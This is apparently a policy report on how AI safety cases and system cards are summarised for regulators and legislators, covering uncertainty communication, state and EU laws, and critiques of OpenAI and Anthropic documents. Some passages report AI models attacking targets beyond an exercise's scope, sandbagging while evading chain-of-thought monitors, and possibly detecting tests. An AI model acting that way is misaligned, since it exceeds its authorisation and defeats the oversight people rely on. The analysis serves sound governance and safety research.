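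Comparisons can still be useful. The seven-day branch has two defeaters: past attackers have used new methods for weeks before anyone detected them, and managers under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimated that answering the doubt about detection would raise the figure from 17% to 25%, while answering the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Detection also looked easier to investigate, so they would start there. That ranking might hold even if all the inputs were somewhat wrong.

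The 17% figure concerns how quickly a company could respond to a particular kind of attack. An executive who saw only the number would probably misread it as a 17% chance that the model is safe, or an 83% chance of a disaster. But if the model could not devise new attacks, it would pose no such risk, however slow the response. Telling the executive only that the model is "safe" would also mislead, because the case depended on a seven-day response that nobody had good reason to expect.

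Assurance 2.0 handles this branch better. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as "unsupported", as does every claim above it, and any probability for those claims is meaningless. An executive would learn more from "unsupported, because attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks and managers may resist a shutdown" than from either the number or the verdict.

### Formats for executives

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the reviewer sign a *sentencing statement*, a personal judgment on whether the system satisfies the claim. The reviewer completes a series of sentences to explain why the judgment is sound, whether the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored, and what evidence could prove the case wrong. They also confirm that they understand the system and the importance of the decision.

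Such a statement would have been useful in the Nimrod project, where the independent adviser signed off work without reading the reports. The adviser would have had to read the reports or make something up to complete the sentences. A lazy reviewer could still fill the form with stock phrases, so an overseer should look for details that apply only to the system being reviewed. The sentence about what could prove the case wrong may be the hardest to fake.

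Barrett and colleagues recommend adding a chart that rates four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of expert agreement and the calculated confidence. They count experts as agreeing only if the reviewers have different incentives, for example because some work for a regulator, so agreement among a developer's own staff would not be enough. In their example for the cyber case, the calculated confidence is low, which they expect would justifiably lead an executive to ask questions.

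The chart is better than a single score because it shows a weak argument even when the evidence is strong. But an executive cannot tell from a "medium" rating for evidence whether the problem is with the monitoring or the shutdown drill. Barrett and colleagues would add a written explanation, which should at least name the most serious remaining doubt. They also want the document to define "unacceptable risk" in figures, such as the chance of losing more than a stated sum or number of lives.

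For some readers, one paper suggests a one-page version of the safety case, like the posters at Britain's nuclear weapons site, as long as it stays true to the full argument. It also suggests a curve showing how likely different amounts of damage are, which would be more informative than "a 10% risk of X", but the paper's own analysis could not supply the data for one. All these proposals are based on earlier research into risk communication, and the paper did not test them on executives or officials.

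### How readers interpret words about probability

Climate scientists have also had to explain their confidence to non-specialists for years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives ordinary words fixed numerical meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give a number for each probability phrase. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when readers had the definitions available. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers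 took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely.

Readers understand probability words better when the number appears beside the word every time, as in "very likely (above 90%)". In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still put the numbers in a footnote to its summary for policymakers, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let scientists print a narrower range when they had the data. For example, if "likely" normally meant 60% to 85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)".

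A safety case that promises "high confidence" and defines the phrase in an appendix will probably have the same trouble. Putting numbers beside the words would reduce the problem but not remove it. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review of this research, note that probability words also have a positive or negative slant. A writer could describe the same low probability by saying "there is a chance that the safeguard will fail", which draws attention to failure, or "it is doubtful that the safeguard will fail", which draws attention to success. They also note that people who communicate uncertainty tend to prefer words, which can help them save face.

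A reviewer can follow this advice and still heed Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about absolute figures, though the two seem to conflict. If test data support a number, the reviewer should print it beside the word. If the number is a judgment, the reviewer can give a range and say whose judgment it is. If nobody can defend even a range, a plain description of the doubt is better than "moderate confidence", because the reader can at least ask what the developer is doing about it.

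### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies and officials may fear that disclosing a document's weaknesses will make readers stop trusting it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

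| What people read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the estimate alone and the estimate with a range were not statistically significant. The vague statement clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers, although the second experiment found no effect on the latter. Across all five experiments, admitting uncertainty reduced trust only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.

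These results should reassure developers who worry about publishing their doubts, but they come from settings quite unlike a safety case. An official report on unemployment describes the present, and its range was only about 5% either side of the estimate. A safety case is largely about future events, its uncertainty may be much larger, and its writer often has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

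In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range around the unemployment figure for some people and doubled it for others, but this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. People noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. Each person saw only one range, so they had nothing to compare it with. A safety summary could supply a comparison, for instance by stating that the developer's estimate of a model's hacking ability has a much wider margin of error than its estimate of how often the misuse filter fails.

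Keeping readers' trust is also the wrong goal when the evidence is poor. Seeing the range of a badly supported estimate should make an overseer trust it less.

### Frequencies, percentages and framing

Percentages can mislead even when they are exact. Suppose a developer's misuse filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, only about 2% of the flagged requests are attacks, though many people would guess that most of them are.

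The answer is easier to find with whole numbers. Out of 10,000 requests, 10 are attacks, and the filter flags nine of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless requests. So fewer than 2% of the alerts are real, and the staff who read them will spend nearly all their time on false alarms. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in the 1990s that people solve such problems more often when given counts, known as *natural frequencies*, instead of percentages.

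Counts work well for explaining evidence about filters and tests, where somebody can count the cases, but less well for explaining confidence in a whole safety case. "We are right 95 times out of 100" makes sense from a weather forecaster, but an AI developer may not have 100 comparable safety cases to count.

Whether a figure describes success or failure also affects how readers respond. Barrett and colleagues advise writers to describe the risk of harm, because positive wording may encourage people to take risks. They cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a drug when told they had a 90% chance of no side effects than when told they had a 10% chance of side effects.

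That advice is reasonable for a company summarising its own product, since the company would be tempted to do the opposite. It is less suitable for a neutral reviewer, who should not use wording that favours either decision. The reviewer could give both versions: "The safeguard worked in 95 of 100 tests and failed in five."

### Do legislators respond in the same way?

Most of this research involved members of the public, but *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compared legislators with the public on what they knew about the cost of policy proposals and what they learned from expert research. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased at first, but became more accurate after they saw the research. Overall, they performed much like the public. This suggests that findings about ordinary readers may apply to legislators too, though a policy's cost is a more familiar subject than the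 safety of an AI model.

The largest experiment on legislators and AI, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), tested what gets legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an American think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The stories and facts stressed either economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. Their own account of the experiment, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

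Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Engagement was 28% higher than in the control group with expert information and 34% higher with stories, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories worked better. The economic and ethical versions did equally well. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

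An accurate summary is useless if nobody opens it. A short example at the start of a safety case, such as how an amateur might use a model to attack a water company, could get a legislator to read on to the evidence. But the experiment does not show that safety cases should tell stories, because it measured only whether offices opened the material, and a legislator can follow a link without understanding what is there. A story about one shocking failure might also give readers an exaggerated idea of how common such failures are.

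### The summary of the Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to disown a summary that concealed how uncertain the full report's estimates were. The project began under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, explains in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials at the predecessor wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year effort. His team traced the chains of equipment failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the probability of each. The team had limited data because no commercial reactor in the country had suffered a meltdown.

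The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) included a table of an American's yearly chance of dying from various causes, including motor vehicles (one in 4,000), lightning (one in two million) and accidents at 100 nuclear plants (one in five billion). The table gave no margin of error, but notes under nearby charts stated that the probabilities of nuclear accidents could be five times higher or lower. The charts counted only people who died soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. The text covered later cancers separately and stated that even after a large accident they would be hard to detect among ordinary cases.

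Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary, and in 1977 the agency appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's general method. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain its margins of error were too narrow. The study's team had lacked data, used some poor statistics and struggled to account for events such as fires that disable several safety systems at once.

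One example shows how hard such faults are for a lay reader to see. The study analyzed a real fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because the compressed air they ran on had run out. The team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to applying the same formula to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank, which would give it a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

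Outside reviewers had trouble finding such errors because the full report was nearly a foot thick and its calculations were very hard to follow. Most policymakers and members of the public who read any of it read the executive summary. Lewis and colleagues found that the summary did not adequately convey the possible consequences of an accident or the uncertainty in the probabilities, and that people had misused it in debates about reactor safety. Lewis told the NRC that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary of the report.

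In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable (NRC, 1979). It told staff to send the critical review to every known recipient of the study, and to stop distributing the summary without the review.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis group's findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by more than a factor of four. Whether or not the study's numbers were too low, the summary gave readers an impression of precision that the analysis could not support.

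Two months later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The study had identified small leaks of cooling water and mistakes by operators as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. So the study's most useful result was its ranking of dangers, although the public debate had been about one number. The NRC had already told its staff that they could use the estimates to compare designs, provided they took account of the criticisms. Bloomfield and Rushby give much the same advice about confidence figures.

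### What a sound test of a summary would measure

Barrett and colleagues recommend testing safety case summaries in randomised trials with different groups of readers. The people who designed a summary should stay out of the feedback sessions so that they don't bias the responses. Barrett and colleagues would call a summary effective if the reader understood its main message and figures without other material and could reach an informed decision. However, "informed" is hard to define in a way that researchers can measure.

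Researchers could test a format for summarising safety cases by checking whether it helps readers tell a good case from a bad one. They would write two versions of a case, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as a shutdown drill that staff failed. They would summarise both in the same format, give each official one summary at random and ask whether to approve the release. If 80% approved the sound case and 20% approved the flawed one, the format would be working well. If 75% approved the flawed one, it would be nearly useless. Researchers need both figures because alarming language could make officials reject the sound case as well as the flawed one.

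Officials should also answer questions about the summary they read. They could explain what the confidence figure refers to, name the most serious doubt, and predict what would happen to the conclusion if a key test proved unreliable. Specialists who had read the full case would answer the same questions. If the officials were consistently more certain than the specialists, the summary would have the same fault as the 1975 one.

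Researchers need to test separately whether readers take in how wide the stated uncertainty is, because people in the unemployment experiment paid little attention to it. They could give one group an estimate that might be wrong by 10% and another group the same estimate with a possible error of a factor of ten. If both groups made the same decisions with equal confidence, the format would not be showing readers how uncertain the estimate is. Asking readers to rate a summary's clarity or trustworthiness would not reveal this, because a misleading document can score well on both.

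Officials are hard to recruit, so early trials could use members of the public, who seem to learn from expert research much as legislators do. Later trials should involve the people who will make the decisions, or the staff who brief them, and give them only as much time as they would have at work. A commissioner with ten minutes may not understand a summary that makes sense after an hour's study.

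## What do legislators and regulators receive from AI companies today?

Officials now receive several kinds of safety document from AI companies, some required by law and others volunteered. California's law has had the most influence in the United States so far, because New York and Illinois modelled theirs on it.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with large revenues. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The company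 must review it every year and publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model. Much of the required content is basic product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by publishing all this in a system card. The law doesn't set a length or level of detail for the summaries, and it doesn't require developers to explain why the results make the model safe enough to release.

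Large AI developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, legislators will get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. They will see individual reports only if the attorney general or the emergency office decides to pass them on.

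To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, companies may black out parts of the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Very little in SB 53 requires the documents to be understandable. Developers must publish them "clearly and conspicuously", which has more to do with making them easy to find than easy to follow. The disclosure rules require plain writing only in incident reports, which must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the public cannot demand to see those reports. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, but a truthful document can still be too technical for any legislator to use.

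Some of this may change as California puts the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats how detailed the frameworks should be as an open question. The report is a good model for such documents. Its first part is for general readers, the introductions to later chapters summarize each argument, and the rest is for the people who have to apply the law.

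### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, which it could perhaps use to require a readable summary. The law firm Davis Polk explains that from 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents.

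Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than those of the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance, so a company could pass with a framework that no legislator can understand. The law provides for both public disclosure of safety practices and confidential reporting channels for employees (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). As of May, the bill gave companies 72 hours to report a critical incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general (Particle News). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties take effect in two stages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier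 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | What the public can read | What officials receive | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Now |
| New York, RAISE Act | Risk management documents | Disclosure filings and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework and other disclosures | Incident reports | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
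| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, in some cases | A report on each model, and further documents on demand | Now, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American think tank AEI's comparison of the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies choose their own safety methods, but a weaker one for letting them choose how clearly to explain those methods, since the need for a plain summary does not change with each new model.

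### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before releasing it in the EU. The report includes the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, so it is closer to a safety case than anything SB 53 requires. The company publishes a summary only if outsiders need one to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

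Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that these powers won't be enough. The Code specifies the steps at which companies must disclose information, but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Some sections require companies to justify their choices, such as their criteria for accepting a level of risk, but companies still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

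### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with a system card of about 250,000 characters, which would take most people nearly three hours to read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a seven-point overview of fewer than 1,000 words, which a minister could read in ten minutes. OpenAI also published the overview as a separate page.

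The overview helpfully starts with its most alarming finding, that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It explains in fairly ordinary words that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also discloses that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The British nuclear regulator wants writers to state weaknesses in the summary, and OpenAI did so here. Other parts are harder to follow, and the overview doesn't explain "full trajectories", "checkpoint encryption" or "Pareto improvement".

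The overview has no top-level claim. Five of its seven points compare Astra with earlier models, for instance as "better aligned" or "more robust". A model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough, and earlier OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The nearest thing to a conclusion is in the much later section on monitoring, where OpenAI writes that its alignment tests "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

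Some important evidence also appears only in the body of the card. In the overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Several sections later, it reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not tell how far a suspicion that the exercise was simulated influenced Astra's behaviour. Both the overview's claim and the test results can be true, but an overseer who read only the overview would get a more favourable impression than one who also read the results.

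OpenAI has also changed the document since publication. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected health scores measured with the wrong settings. OpenAI lists these changes at the top, which is good practice, but an official briefed on the day of release would have to reopen the document to find them.

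### Reading Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and, every few months, a longer report on the risks from its models as a group. The August edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The summary of findings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins on page 9.

The chapter on misalignment, which concerns models that act against their developers' intentions, resembles a safety case. It begins on page 17 and rests on eight numbered claims, some divided into smaller ones. One claim is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways in which harm could happen. Many safety documents leave that assumption unstated, and writing it down lets readers challenge it. A list of limitations starts on page 67, the overall assessment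 is on page 71, and a review of that assessment, written by Anthropic's own model Claude, starts on page 72.

The claims are hard for an outsider to understand. One concerns "unknown severe context-dependent misalignment", and others describe outcomes as "somewhat unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic defines terms in a section that begins on page 22, but readers of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports misjudged similar phrases even with the definitions in front of them.

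The report also shows how much a one-word rating can leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and most news coverage led with that change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* instead highlighted that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A regulator would probably want to know about that lapse at least as much as the new rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic's admission that it was "less confident" in one of its assessments of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements.

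Even professional readers can misread the report. SiliconANGLE described it as covering two categories of risk, but it covers at least three: misalignment, AI that automates research, and biological and chemical weapons. That is one news story, written on the day of publication, so it is weak evidence of how other readers fared. The report's evidence also stops on 15 July, a month before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

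METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, provides the closest thing to a check on completeness. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the previous edition's argument that automated research posed very low risk. METR had access to some unpublished material, and the review concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had also withheld an appendix from that edition, listing it in the contents as "[Appendix redacted]". A lay reader would have had trouble judging either gap without the unpublished evidence. METR's review of the August misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared more than two months after the report. The review discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but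 did neither.

### When is a scoring rule a value judgment?

Martino Lena's main complaint is that companies present choices about values as technical method. One of her examples comes from Astra's biology tests. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a test question, nobody can tell whether it knew the answer. OpenAI counts these refusals as correct answers. For four tests of laboratory skill, the system card also gives the scores without counting refusals as correct.

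| Test | Score without adjustment | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge for making biological threats | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The rule changes the outcome of only the third test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra's unadjusted score is equivalent to 38 correct answers, and the adjustment adds 16 more for questions it refused. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran separate biology tests for the same card, leaves out refused questions, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. If testers instead assumed that the model would have guessed among the four options, they would add about four correct answers rather than 16, and the score would be 70%, below the threshold.

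No experiment on those 60 questions can show which rule is best, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Counting refusals as successes may exaggerate the model's ability and lead to unnecessary safeguards, while ignoring them may hide a dangerous ability. Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible and that the company partly disclosed it, but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical decision. That objection is slightly harsh, since OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound" and explains why. But a legislator would have to know what statisticians mean by "conservative" to realise that the company had chosen between two kinds of error.

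The same card contains a judgment that Martino Lena does not discuss. To decide whether Astra could help experts design new biological threats, OpenAI introduced three new tests and set their thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says each threshold was difficult to set. Astra scored below all three, so OpenAI did not apply its strictest biological safeguards. Although the scores are measurements, the thresholds depend on how much evidence of danger the company thinks should trigger action.

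### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Martino Lena's second example has higher stakes. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*, and OpenAI uses other AI systems to read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has much more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes there. When testers gave the models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. In another test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol almost every time, but Astra less than 11% of the time.

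OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model's good behaviour is the main safeguard and monitoring is an extra layer. It also found that monitors were much better at detecting most kinds of sabotage when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

A reader without technical training can find a weakness in this argument. Part of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour is that it received 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the chain of thought, so if Astra reveals less there, part of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Other evidence does not have this problem. For example, when OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI tells readers to consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring,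 but does not say how much those limits weaken its case.

Better measurements would help settle how often Astra misbehaves unseen, but they could not settle how much monitoring is worth giving up for a more useful and apparently better-behaved model. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It does not specify the limit in that promise, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it before the next release. Martino Lena describes the promise more strongly, as a commitment to accept no further loss.

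Her third example is a decision by company leaders. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, its chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model opens with an executive summary, but a test result cannot explain why a company let evaluators in on one occasion but not another.

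### A public list of judgments to declare

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would declare what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could compare companies and ask why one regularly differs from the rest. She wants the list in the next revision of the Code and thinks the first version could draw on documents that are already public.

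An entry for Astra's biology test might read: "We counted refusals as correct answers because we would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss one. Without this rule, the score falls from 90% to 63%, below our threshold of 80%." A legislator could understand this reasoning and disagree with it.

Companies will object to the extra work. Martino Lena estimates that a model's safety depends on dozens of such decisions, and each would need an entry. But the developer has already made the decisions, and OpenAI's Astra card already contains most of what the example needs. The regulator may have more work than the companies, because the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to read every entry from every company. A sensible first version would cover only decisions that could affect whether a model passes a threshold or goes on sale.

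Box-ticking is a more serious danger, as the Nimrod safety case showed. A company could write "we took a precautionary approach" in every box. The Office could make this harder by requiring each entry to name the main alternative and give the result it would have produced, as the example does. A company could still pick a weak alternative to make its own choice look good. Companies might also treat anything missing from the list as not worth declaring, so the Office would need to add new items as it found them.

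Trade secrecy seems to be the weakest objection for most entries. Rules for counting refusals reveal nothing about how to build a model, and all three of Martino Lena's examples come from public sources. Some entries would be security-sensitive, because an attacker would want to know how much misbehaviour a monitor misses. California's approach could work for those entries. The company would give the regulator the full entry and publish a version that shows what kind of information it removed and why. The public would then at least know that someone had made a judgment at that point.

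The Office could not tell from the list whether a judgment was acceptable. Martino Lena thinks fixed standards are too ambitious while the technology is changing this fast, and she may be right. But without any standard, a company could openly declare a poor choice and carry on with it, unless the Office was ready to use its power to request corrective measures.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the judge

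In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would have evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of mass casualties or very costly damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to suspend the model's release or use, and a judge would make the final decision.

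Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its draft AI bill (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Safety advocates attacked the draft, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model under its framework. It would also override some state rules on public disclosure and incident reporting, which could remove parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked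 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

In a safety case, the developer normally has to show that its system is safe. The draft reverses that burden, because the government would have to convince a judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The reversal matters most when there is little evidence. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In court, that lack of evidence would count against the government, rather than against OpenAI as it would in a safety case.

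If the Commerce Department had tried to stop Astra, its lawyers could easily have shown that the model was capable of serious cyberattacks, because OpenAI had said so publicly. To show that an attack was imminent, they would also have needed evidence that somebody was likely to get past the safeguards soon, or that the model would attack on its own. They might have cited the 60 simulated runs in which Astra attacked targets outside its exercise. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that Astra may have realised the exercise was simulated, and that clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour. The judge would then have had to decide how well a simulation predicts real conduct, a question the institute that ran the test had not yet answered.

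A judge would have some advantages over a minister reading a system card, because each side would call experts and opposing lawyers would look for flaws in their evidence. But companies' current documents would be of limited use in the hearing, since calling a model "better aligned than its predecessor" or its risk "low" doesn't establish whether harm is imminent. The evaluator would have to address the legal test directly in the report and explain each step from the evaluation results to the expected harm. Court proceedings could also make companies less candid. A developer that counts refusals as correct answers, out of caution, gives the government a higher score to use against it, so its lawyers might advise it to stop doing so.

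## In which units can AI risk be regulated?

A judge or regulator needs something to measure in order to apply a safety rule. A *regulatory currency* is the unit in which lawmakers write a rule and officials measure compliance. Speed limits, for example, use kilometres per hour. AI laws and company policies use several currencies, including computing power, capability levels and numbers of deaths.

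Four questions help to judge whether a currency is a good one:

1. Can different teams measure it and get the same answer?
2. Does it rise and fall with the harm that lawmakers want to prevent?
3. Can somebody outside the company check it?
4. Can a citizen say how much is too much, and give reasons?

A unit that passes the last test is *deliberable*, meaning that citizens and their representatives can compare the risk it measures with other risks and set a limit through debate. Speed passes all four tests, and no unit for AI risk does as well. Any two working radar guns will give the same reading, faster crashes kill more people, the police take the readings, and residents can argue about whether the limit outside a school should be 30 or 50.

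### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

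Developers can estimate the figure before they start. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would pass the European line but not the Californian one. If a company had 10,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would reach the European line in about 29 days and the Californian line in about 290.

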